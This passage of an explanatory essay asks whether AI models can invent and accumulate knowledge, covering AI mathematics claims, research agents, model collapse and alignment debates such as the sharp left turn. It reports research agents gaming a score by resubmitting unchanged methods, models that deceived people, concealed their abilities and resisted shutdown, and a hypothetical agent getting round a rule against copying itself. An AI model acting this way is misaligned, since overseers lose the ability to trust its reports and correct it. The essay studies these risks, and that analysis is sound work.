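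Also on 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. According to Strassler, Anthropic claimed the same result at about the same time. The coincidence may mean the necessary ideas were already in the literature and within reach of any sufficiently capable model, much as natural selection was within reach of both Darwin and Wallace. Rumours between the companies could also explain it.

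The model must have some way of estimating which combinations of ideas in the literature are promising, because there are far more than it could try in three hours. These results therefore required a form of discernment as well as patience and wide reading, though the model's users could check the results afterwards with a proof assistant.

### Importance without usefulness

Mathematicians disagree about how much the October results matter. One manuscript claims a large improvement in matrix multiplication, with the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices growing like n^2.25. The exponent is 3 for the usual method, about 2.81 for Strassen's, and about 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's. By 2026 mathematicians had lowered it to about 2.37, but with methods that save time only on impossibly large matrices.

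Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared this to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre. But according to a summary that thezvi quotes, nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. AlphaEvolve's saving of one multiplication was also new, but it was far from the record for ω.

Results are also less important if people can't learn from them. Strassler thinks most of the October papers are too long and technical to be of much use, even if they are correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

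Soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists published an open letter about how AI companies use open problems. They warned that companies treating these problems as benchmarks could close lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. They didn't deny that the models have produced new results. But they value a famous problem largely for what people invent while trying to solve it, and a proof that nobody can follow may not provide any such inventions. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter.

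### A disputed enzyme

Credit is even harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times (2026).

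If the group is right, Claude had the benefit of years of laboratory work by people who had already judged the system worth studying. Claude may still have noticed something the group had missed, as Swanson did with fish oil. But the announcement alone doesn't show how much Claude added, and a reader can't check the answer with a program such as Lean.

The case also shows how a model could learn about unpublished research without anyone stealing it, since scientists enter their findings into chatbots to get help with them. Outsiders would need the full conversations and the dates of the laboratory results to tell what the model contributed.

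### The cases by grade of novelty

GPT-5's answers to the Erdős problems were at best new text, since the solutions were already in print. The other mathematical cases are new results, provided that they are correct:

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what checked the answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 lists | DeepMind researchers | A scoring program | How much credit the scorer deserves |
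| Matrix multiplication in 48 steps | DeepMind researchers | Direct calculation | How much credit the search program deserves |
| Unit distances | OpenAI, using Erdős's question | Outside mathematicians | Training data and number of attempts |
| Limit on the zeros of the zeta function | OpenAI | Lean, with a repeat check by an outsider | Training data, computing used and extent of human help |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, after hearing of a rival's success | Lean, but not for the argument in the paper | Whether the model had seen unpublished work |
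| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | Lean and five invited physicists | The argument in ordinary language |

The enzyme system is probably a new result too, though the Copenhagen group may deserve most of the credit for it.

Lack of information about training affects the OpenAI cases most. The company has not said what mathematics the unreleased model was trained on, whether its reinforcement learning included similar problems, or how much its staff selected from the output. These details would not make a correct theorem less new, but they affect how much success on one problem implies about the next. A model trained on thousands of related problems might do much worse in a field without such problems to train on.

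These results are nevertheless enough to answer Wyeth's question. They fit Gopnik and Farrell's comparison of AI systems with markets fairly well, since markets also combine what many people know. The comparison with a library now looks much weaker, because a library only stores what people have written, while AI systems have also proved new theorems.

### Whether any new concept has appeared

As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no new physics concept that came from AI. In mathematics, the reactions since October have mostly been about whether AI proofs are correct, readable and important, and have not produced a widely accepted example of a new concept.

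The sieve in the zeta paper is perhaps the closest candidate. It is a new tool, and four other papers in the release cite the zeta paper. At least one later paper outside the release also builds on the result. However, mathematicians have used sieves for centuries, and other papers rely mainly on the theorem about zeros, whose statement Bernhard Riemann could have understood in 1859.

The model's results have begun to support one another in other ways. One paper claims that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for whole-number solutions by 1970. They hoped to extend it to fractions by finding a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues,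 the model's proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same release. The results are therefore accumulating on a small scale, but neither supporting result had outside confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote, and mistakes can accumulate in the same way, as the sign error showed.

Even if an AI system has produced a new concept, it may be too early to recognise it. Mathematicians took decades to absorb Cayley's algebra of matrices. A useful definition could be on page 140 of a manuscript that nobody has managed to read. People or other models also have to understand a concept well enough to use it elsewhere.

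OpenAI's method of testing also favours new results over new concepts. Testers have to state each open problem in existing concepts, and the model succeeds by proving or refuting that statement. Mathematicians have often invented concepts to solve old problems, but the test doesn't require a new concept if the model can solve the problem without one. Nor does it test for inventions like Cayley's algebra, which did not answer a question that mathematicians had already posed.

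A better test would be the unsolved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles (the *mass gap*). Witten sees nothing comparable to Balaban's work for this part, and he guesses that a proof is a long way off. Arthur Jaffe and Witten wrote in their official account of the problem that no existing ideas pointed towards a proof of a gap that holds however large the region of space. If they are right, a model could not find a proof just by patiently combining known methods.

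## Whether models can judge and accumulate ideas without an outside check

With a proof checker, a model can keep only its valid proofs. No program can similarly check an economic theory, an interpretation of a historical document or a choice of which experiment to run next. People have still made progress in such fields by arguing, teaching and writing things down. To do so on their own, models would have to recognize good ideas and pass them from one model to the next without losing them.

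### Research with and without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had written the original papers marked the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, and computers for experiments.

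The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents did worse once experiments failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their money unspent. Every experiment gave them outside evidence, but they lacked the judgment to tell which experiments would settle the question and what a failure meant.

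The agents could recognize bad work to some extent. A separate copy of the model repeatedly reviewed their drafts and never recommended accepting one. It found many of the faults that the authors later noticed, but listed the serious ones among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the reviewing programs they consulted. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if developers used its verdicts as rewards in training. However, a reviewer that rejected every paper would have had the same record, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could pick out a good paper.

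Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had found nothing useful. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question failed in much the same way. Human reviewers are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

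Agents running on the same model did much better when they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents devise training methods to reduce a fault in a small language model, such as its tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each of several tests, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that their method achieved,

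(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 0.5 on two tests and 0.02 on a third, its geometric mean would be 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.35 or so, so neglecting one test was costly.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. But it suggests that the model's weakness in the NeurIPS experiment was more in knowing what to aim for than in carrying out research. The scored task was also easier because each method took only about half an hour to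 train, so a bad choice wasted little time.

However, a score can be misleading. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation.

Without a score, mistakes may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by agents could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error. All five will miss it 0.24 per cent of the time if their chances are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Later work will build on the errors they all miss.

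### Training models on what models write

Developers could help models accumulate knowledge by training each new model on what earlier ones wrote. But rare ideas might then disappear even if nobody judged them bad. Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues introduced the term *model collapse* for how models deteriorate over several generations of such training. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

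Suppose two out of 1,000 medical texts mention a rare side effect of a drug. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of mentioning the side effect. The chance that none of them does is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. If that happens, a model trained only on the new texts will not learn about the side effect. If one text mentions it, the next model will mention it half as often as the first did. Over successive models trained this way, the number of mentions rises and falls by chance, but it stays at zero once it gets there.

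| Texts mentioning the side effect at the start | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 generations | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 20 in 1,000 | almost never | 0.2% | 3% |

Every model in this example is a perfect learner, so the loss comes entirely from sampling. Small human groups can lose skills the same way, though Henrich rejected this explanation for Tasmania.

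Something similar happens to measurements. If a program fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the curve and repeats the process with those, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 per cent each round, and after 100 rounds it averages about 37 per cent of its original value. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance eventually falls to zero, leaving a single value. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little written text may suffer collapse earlier and more severely, because they are often among the rare cases.

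One remedy is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the real data, but avoided it when the output was added to that data. In the medical example, the two original texts would remain in every training set, but they could still become hard to learn from, since after ten generations they might be the only two among 11,000. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a result in which mixing real and generated data did not prevent collapse, and suggests that developers may need to add fresh real data every time.

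Keeping the original data protects old knowledge but doesn't add to it. Much of the research on model collapse measures how well a model still fits the original data, but a community that made discoveries would also move away from that data. Accumulation depends on whether selection favours better ideas strongly enough to outweigh accidental losses.

Developers can select by training only on good outputs. If they are twice as likely to keep a text that mentions the side effect as one that doesn't, the odds that a text mentions it double each generation. Leaving chance aside, the share that do grows from 0.2 per cent to just over half in nine generations. AlphaGo Zero could improve by training on its own games because the rules of Go determine who won.

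Without an outside check, the model has to choose the good outputs itself. If it is biased toward familiar ideas and is half as likely to keep a text about the side effect, the share of such texts falls from 2 per cent to 0.002 per cent in ten generations. Biased selection like this makes collapse faster, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* examines it as a cause. Keeping good outputs therefore prevents collapse only if the judge can recognize good ideas that are unusual.

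### Similar answers from different models

A group of models might avoid some of these losses if its members had different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models often give similar answers to open questions. The researchers asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues don't know why different companies' models are so alike, but suggest that the models may share data sources or have trained on text from other models.

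*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the similarity. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief will score as fairly similar because both are short metaphors about time. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

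The content of the answers also shows a strong preference for one idea. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent included a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, though, and nobody knows how often they would do so given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

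Prompts can increase variety on some measures. When the researchers told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

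In Henrich's model of skill and population, less variety slows progress because fewer learners surpass the person they copy. The skill that needed about 616 learners to grow would need about 675,000 if attempts at it varied half as much. A company could run that many copies of a model, but copies that all try the same thing add almost nothing to the effective number of learners. They also give one another fewer ideas to combine.

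The automated researchers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues also kept to a narrow range of methods. When the fault was agreeing with users, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic approach, which was already prominent in the literature. Yet their scores kept rising, and teams that explored more widely did no better. When the researchers accepted only unusual methods, the scores were as good or better, but results on a separate behavioural test improved for one fault and worsened for another. Variety may matter more for finding an approach that isn't in the literature than for improving a score with known methods.

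### Groups that build on one another's work

Artificial agents can accumulate skills over generations. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and his colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning and let them observe agents from the previous generation. When the training balanced this observation with independent exploration, later generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. Some groups accumulated skills in their weights and others through in-context learning. This is a simple version of the ratchet effect in human culture, but the agents were not language models, and they received rewards for doing well.

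The same year, Eleni Nisioti and her colleagues tested groups of language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine things such as fire and water to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which all members always shared information with each other. Studies of people have found the same pattern, probably because a fully connected group tends to pursue the first promising idea, while members working separately have time to find several. But the game's rules determined which combinations worked, so the models didn't have to judge their own inventions.

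Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence from real research tasks. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with notes on what it had already tried. The five agents in a team shared their code and results on a forum. Removing the forum cut the improvement on one fault from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the maximum. In another comparison, removing a shared survey of earlier research cut it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, so these results are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that the agents were building on earlier work.

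Keeping notes doesn't always help models improve. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI let leading models write down lessons from a complicated board game. The models failed to improve over 30 attempts, even though they had results from the game to learn from. A useful lesson has to identify why something happened and when the same advice will apply again, which is harder than recording what happened.

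### Turning a document into a weight update

Notes leave a model's weights unchanged, and Byrnes thinks real understanding has to be in the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick way to put a document's contents there. A second network, called a *hypernetwork*, takes the activations the document produces in a language model and outputs a small set of changes to the model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its input.

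The changes are small because the hypernetwork doesn't produce a new number for every weight. If W is a table of weights inside the model, the modified table is

W′ = W + αBA,

where A and B are much thinner tables and α controls the size of the change. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, A could have 8 rows and B could have 8 columns. The hypernetwork would then supply 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Engineers call this kind of add-on a LoRA adapter. They can attach it or remove it without altering the original weights.

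To train the hypernetwork, the researchers gave the model a document c and a question x, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible answers y. They then removed the document, attached the adapter and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce

KL(P(y | x, c) ‖ P′(y | x)),

where P′ gives the probabilities with the adapter attached and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. After training on about 3.2 million texts, the hypernetwork could process a new document in under a second. Ordinary training on questions about the document took over 100 seconds.

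On short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model with the adapter reached 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its input. On one set of long documents the figure was about 85 per cent, but on two others it was 48 to 54 per cent. The adapter could also interfere with what the model already knew. When the researchers used it to add a book chapter unrelated to the questions, the model answered them worse than it did with the same chapter in its input.

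*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a much larger model, with 284 billion weights. Given the correct preceding tokens, the model's first guess for the next token was right 84.9 per cent of the time with the adapter and 63.4 per cent without it. The documents were no longer than 4,096 tokens, or several pages. The test measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it can reason with what the text says, and a company ran it on its own system.

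Doc-to-LoRA falls short of what Byrnes means by continual learning. An adapter can last, but the hypernetwork that generates it is trained to reproduce the answers the model would give with the document in its input. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its input, the hypernetwork has learned to reproduce that lack of understanding. The hypernetwork also processes the sections of a long document separately. It would encode a chapter on eigenvectors using the original model, without the adapter for the earlier chapter on matrices, so the encoding couldn't build on that earlier chapter.

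Developers could try using the method in a loop. They could attach the adapter for the first chapter, have the modified model work through exercises, and turn its solutions into another adapter before moving on to the next chapter. Byrnes would probably count this as continual learning but doubt that it could go far. The model would still have to decide which of its solutions were right and which were worth keeping. Mistakes would also go into the weights, where they might be harder to find than in a file of notes.

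### How models compare with human communities

Models already have some advantages over people in accumulating knowledge, but mostly in copying and speed:

| | Human communities | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Learners forget and misunderstand, though writing helps | Files and weights copy exactly, but training and adapters lose detail |
| Variety | People have different experiences, training and aims | Copies share the same weights, and different models often have similar ideas |
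| Selection | Experiments, argument, competition and expert judgement | Effective with a good score, but poor so far in tests of open-ended research |
| Speed | A researcher needs years of education | A model can make many attempts in a day |
| Contact with the world | Direct, and part of everyday life | Through software, data and any equipment that people connect |

Exact copying preserves errors as well as discoveries, so it helps only if someone can tell them apart. Faster generations likewise speed up progress only where selection works; otherwise they speed up losses. Ten human generations take two or three centuries, but ten generations of models could take weeks if each model were small and quick to train. The rare side effect would be just as likely to disappear over ten short generations as over ten long ones.

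How easily models can test their ideas against the world depends on the field. Agents doing AI research can run their experiments on computers, so they can test an idea within hours. In medicine they would need laboratories and patients, and some results would take years. If models begin to accumulate knowledge on their own, they will probably do so first in fields where experiments are quick and cheap, provided they learn to choose good experiments.

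People have rarely had to manage without outside checks either. A hunter whose arrows missed went hungry, and mathematicians can check one another's proofs. Where such checks were weak, people also preserved mistakes for a long time. Physicians elaborated the theory behind bloodletting for about two thousand years before doctors began, in the nineteenth century, to count systematically how many of the patients they bled recovered.

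## What the answer changes for AI alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in untested situations. This is easier if a model's ideas stay close to what people have written, because its overseers can recognise what it proposes. A model that keeps inventing concepts and acting on them creates situations that its safety training didn't cover.

For example, developers might train an agent never to copy its weights to another computer. The agent might later work out that it can pass its habits to a new model by writing that model's training data. The rule about copying doesn't cover this, and the agent's long record of obeying that rule doesn't show what it will do now.

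Byrnes illustrates the problem with a fictional designer who builds human beings in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. She wants them to pass on their genes, so she gives them drives that work well there. For instance, she makes them enjoy looking out from a height, which helps them spot food and danger. When she returns in 2025, some people satisfy that drive by exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Their drives haven't changed, but people have invented new ways to satisfy them.

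### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of this worry is in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects that an AI system will at some point generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He calls this the *sharp left turn* and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over. This could happen without the system redesigning itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their brains.

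Soares bases the prediction on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. For most of prehistory these drives produced children anyway. Then people learned enough about reproduction to invent effective contraception and used it to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky adds in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that this happened late, in a burst of new technology long after farming began. An observer who had watched people for tens of thousands of years before that could easily have concluded that their desires would always lead to reproduction.

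Soares imagines a company that trains a system in video games. The system learns to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Soares expects that after the sharp left turn, whatever the system learned about forming accurate beliefs will still work, but its training to accept shutdown will fail, because a system with almost any goal can do more to achieve it if it keeps running.

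According to Soares and Yudkowsky, abilities generalise further than alignment because the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not unwanted goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of a model that has wrongly learned that logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, it might answer 2.91 instead of 3.91. If it uses this number to design a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, so it can trace and fix the error. If the model has instead learned to be nice but also to make people depend on it, no calculation will fail as a result. The model may notice the desire to make people depend on it, but whether it tries to change that desire will depend on its other desires.

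Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to training it to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. Everything else the AI has learned about addition leads to 444, so the exception will probably fail on unfamiliar problems.

Human evolution is a single case, and researchers disagree about how bad the result was. Byrnes mentions some who think natural selection did fairly well, since most people still want children. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and helpfulness mean during pretraining, before developers try to instill those traits. A model can understand honesty without being honest, but developers can at least build on a concept it already has.

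### Why alignment might generalise further

Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a small child can tell that something has gone wrong long before she can fix it. Byrnes sums up the argument by saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can teach a model their preferences, those preferences can apply to plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

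Millidge also draws on how companies train chatbots. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. The part that produces the score can be very simple, sometimes a single layer on top of a language model, which suggests that the language model already contains most of the information needed to predict those preferences. People write about their values constantly, so pretraining provides plenty of examples. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad and usually do little harm, whereas the same caution won't help a system finish a bridge it isn't sure how to build.

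Experiments in mathematics provide some support for this. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on problems from the three easier levels of a standard test and found that it could usefully score solutions to problems from the two hardest. But a correct answer means the same thing at every level of a mathematics test, whereas the consequences of a plan depend on a world that the overseers only partly understand. Yudkowsky argues that they can't tell from the plan alone whether those consequences will be good. For example, someone who strongly opposes plagues may still not recognise a genetic sequence that would cause one.

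Millidge acknowledges that a capable model trained directly against a weaker reward model can find answers that score well without being good. The human ratings may also be slightly wrong to begin with, for example by rewarding agreeable answers over sincere ones. Judging work is also not always easier than doing it. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers did all the engineering but were poor judges of which experiments mattered.

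Both sides can cite experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes such effects as strange and hard to predict from the training examples. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. These results suggest that a trait can carry over widely, as Millidge hopes, but that it may not be the trait developers meant to teach.

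### How much a system learns without supervision

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system learns without people. People now take part in nearly every step. A model suggests something, and a person decides whether to use it and can object to a new option before anything else depends on it. Millidge's argument works fairly well under these conditions. Soares's argument applies to a system that generates ideas, selects them and builds on them by itself, so that its concepts and options change many times before anyone checks.

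Suppose each new option a system discovers has a 1 per cent chance of leading it to behave badly in a way its training didn't prevent. The chance that at least one has done so is about 10 per cent after ten options and more than 99 per cent after 500. Overseers who review the work after every ten options will still encounter bad ones, but they can remove them before the system has built hundreds of further ideas on them.

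*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* defines "optimization slack" as how much room a system has to learn between corrections. Evolution left brains enormous slack, because natural selection responded only to whether their owners reproduced. A model has little slack if people rate every answer, but could have a lot if it chooses its own training data. A commenter on the essay doubted that measuring slack would end the dispute, because people who agree with Soares would want to know what humanity would do about even a small amount.

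Byrnes leans towards pessimism. He expects people to build AI systems that can work without them, because a system running a company, for example, would have to keep working things out for itself. He also thinks obedience isn't enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks risks a catastrophic leak for little benefit, and an obedient system would help with it. To argue against the research, a system would need good judgement that didn't come from its users' preferences, and Byrnes doubts that current training methods can provide this.

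### What overseers would have to understand

If Gopnik and her colleagues are right, overseers will mostly see ideas that somebody already understands, and they can call in a specialist when they don't recognise one. But a model's plans may still be too long to follow, like OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. An overseer could understand every concept in a thousand-page business plan and still not see what the plan would lead to.

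New concepts cause a different problem, because old rules may no longer clearly apply. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose idea of lying depends on one way of describing the world, until it adopts a better one. He also worries about systems that obey only the letter of a rule. A system that has learned not to lie might gain power by other means, such as misleading people with true statements.

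Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that alignment can tolerate some error if developers aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system has to recognise forbidden actions reliably enough, but its goals for the future don't have to match people's exactly. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise most cats without processing images as people do. This aim is more achievable than perfect values, though misjudging whether an action would seize power is far more serious than misclassifying an image.

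The way a system accumulates knowledge also affects how well people can supervise it. Pope's view suggests that models could achieve a lot by sharing what they learn through written records, which overseers can read. If Byrnes is right that deep understanding has to be in the weights, the most capable systems will keep much of their new knowledge in a form that people can't read directly.

### What good behaviour today is evidence of

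Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour by chatbots as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He thinks current models behave fairly well even in situations somewhat unlike their training, and that this should count as some evidence that alignment is easier. Soares had already argued that a model's correct answers to moral questions are weak evidence, because he would expect them before the sharp left turn whether or not alignment is hard.

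The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model's good behaviour is robust or shallow. If robust alignment would produce today's results with probability 0.9, and shallow alignment would produce them with probability 0.8, then seeing those results should raise her estimate that it is robust only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

If shallow alignment would produce them with probability 0.3, her estimate should rise to 75 per cent. Soares's view implies something like the first pair of figures, and Carlsmith's something closer to the second. Soares admits that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

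Good behaviour in today's models is better evidence about future systems if those systems will learn in much the same way, as Pope expects. Byrnes expects the dangerous systems to use a new learning method, and nobody has been able to test alignment in such a system. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* raises the further worry that models may be friendly partly because they generalise poorly. Researchers could test this by checking whether models that generalise better in other ways are also more likely to abandon their good behaviour.

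### How suddenly abilities might rise

Pope expects gradual progress because he sees no large amount of wasted learning that AI developers could recover. Gopnik and her colleagues also give little reason to expect a leap from language models, although a system that actively learned about the world would be a different technology. Yudkowsky's argument about prediction is compatible with either gradual progress or a leap, since it removes a ceiling on a model's ability but doesn't show how fast that ability will grow. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that once general AI can do science, it will probably far outperform people immediately or very quickly.

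A reader of Byrnes's post argued that progress would be gradual because it takes so much computing power. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so a 10 per cent improvement takes nearly seven times as much (1.1²⁰). If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the reader said, alignment methods that work on one will probably work on the next.

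Byrnes answered that human abilities grew enormously without any increase in brainpower, so the cost of computing doesn't limit a system that has begun to learn for itself. He guesses that the transition will take more than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time. Two years would be enough to run many tests, but only if developers recognise that the transition has begun.

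### Limited models that help to build less limited ones

Even if models trained on text can't keep inventing concepts, they could help people build a system that can. Such a system might need only a new learning algorithm, which could be a short program. Language models could write thousands of candidates and score each one on how well it learns, and developers could keep the best. Agents have so far done much better at research when they had a score to improve.

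Carlsmith hopes to use the same kind of help for safety, with moderately capable models working on how to align their successors. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* similarly argues that current systems can assist with alignment research. The automated researchers' success at reducing known faults in a small model is some evidence for this. Anthropic also scored the agents' methods on a test they had never seen, to check that the improvements weren't specific to the tests they had practised on. But the developers had already identified those faults and worked out how to measure them. Nobody can write a similar test for a fault that will appear only after a system has developed new concepts.

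Byrnes therefore doubts that language models will do most alignment research. He thinks they can make researchers perhaps 50 per cent more productive, but that a tenfold gain would require the kind of systems that researchers are trying to make safe. If he is right, limited models could bring more dangerous systems sooner without first solving the hardest safety problems.

Models can also pass on faults when developers use their output to train other models. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, removing visibly bad examples may not be enough, because unwanted traits can survive in subtler patterns. A limited model could therefore affect the behaviour of a far more capable successor.

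### Harm from familiar ideas

A model that never forms a new concept can still be dangerous. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. It spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix. An AI agent could do similar damage by finding and attacking computers that still have known flaws, and thousands of copies could do this at once.

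A model also doesn't need original ideas to resist control, because it can learn how from the many examples of deception, theft and blackmail in human writing. Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people, concealed their abilities and resisted shutdown, mostly in pursuit of recognisable goals such as completing a task.

If models can't move far beyond their training data, that would help defenders, who could prepare for methods people already know. But preparing still takes time, money and attention. When the WannaCry ransomware spread, a patch had been available for two months, and many organisations hadn't installed it.
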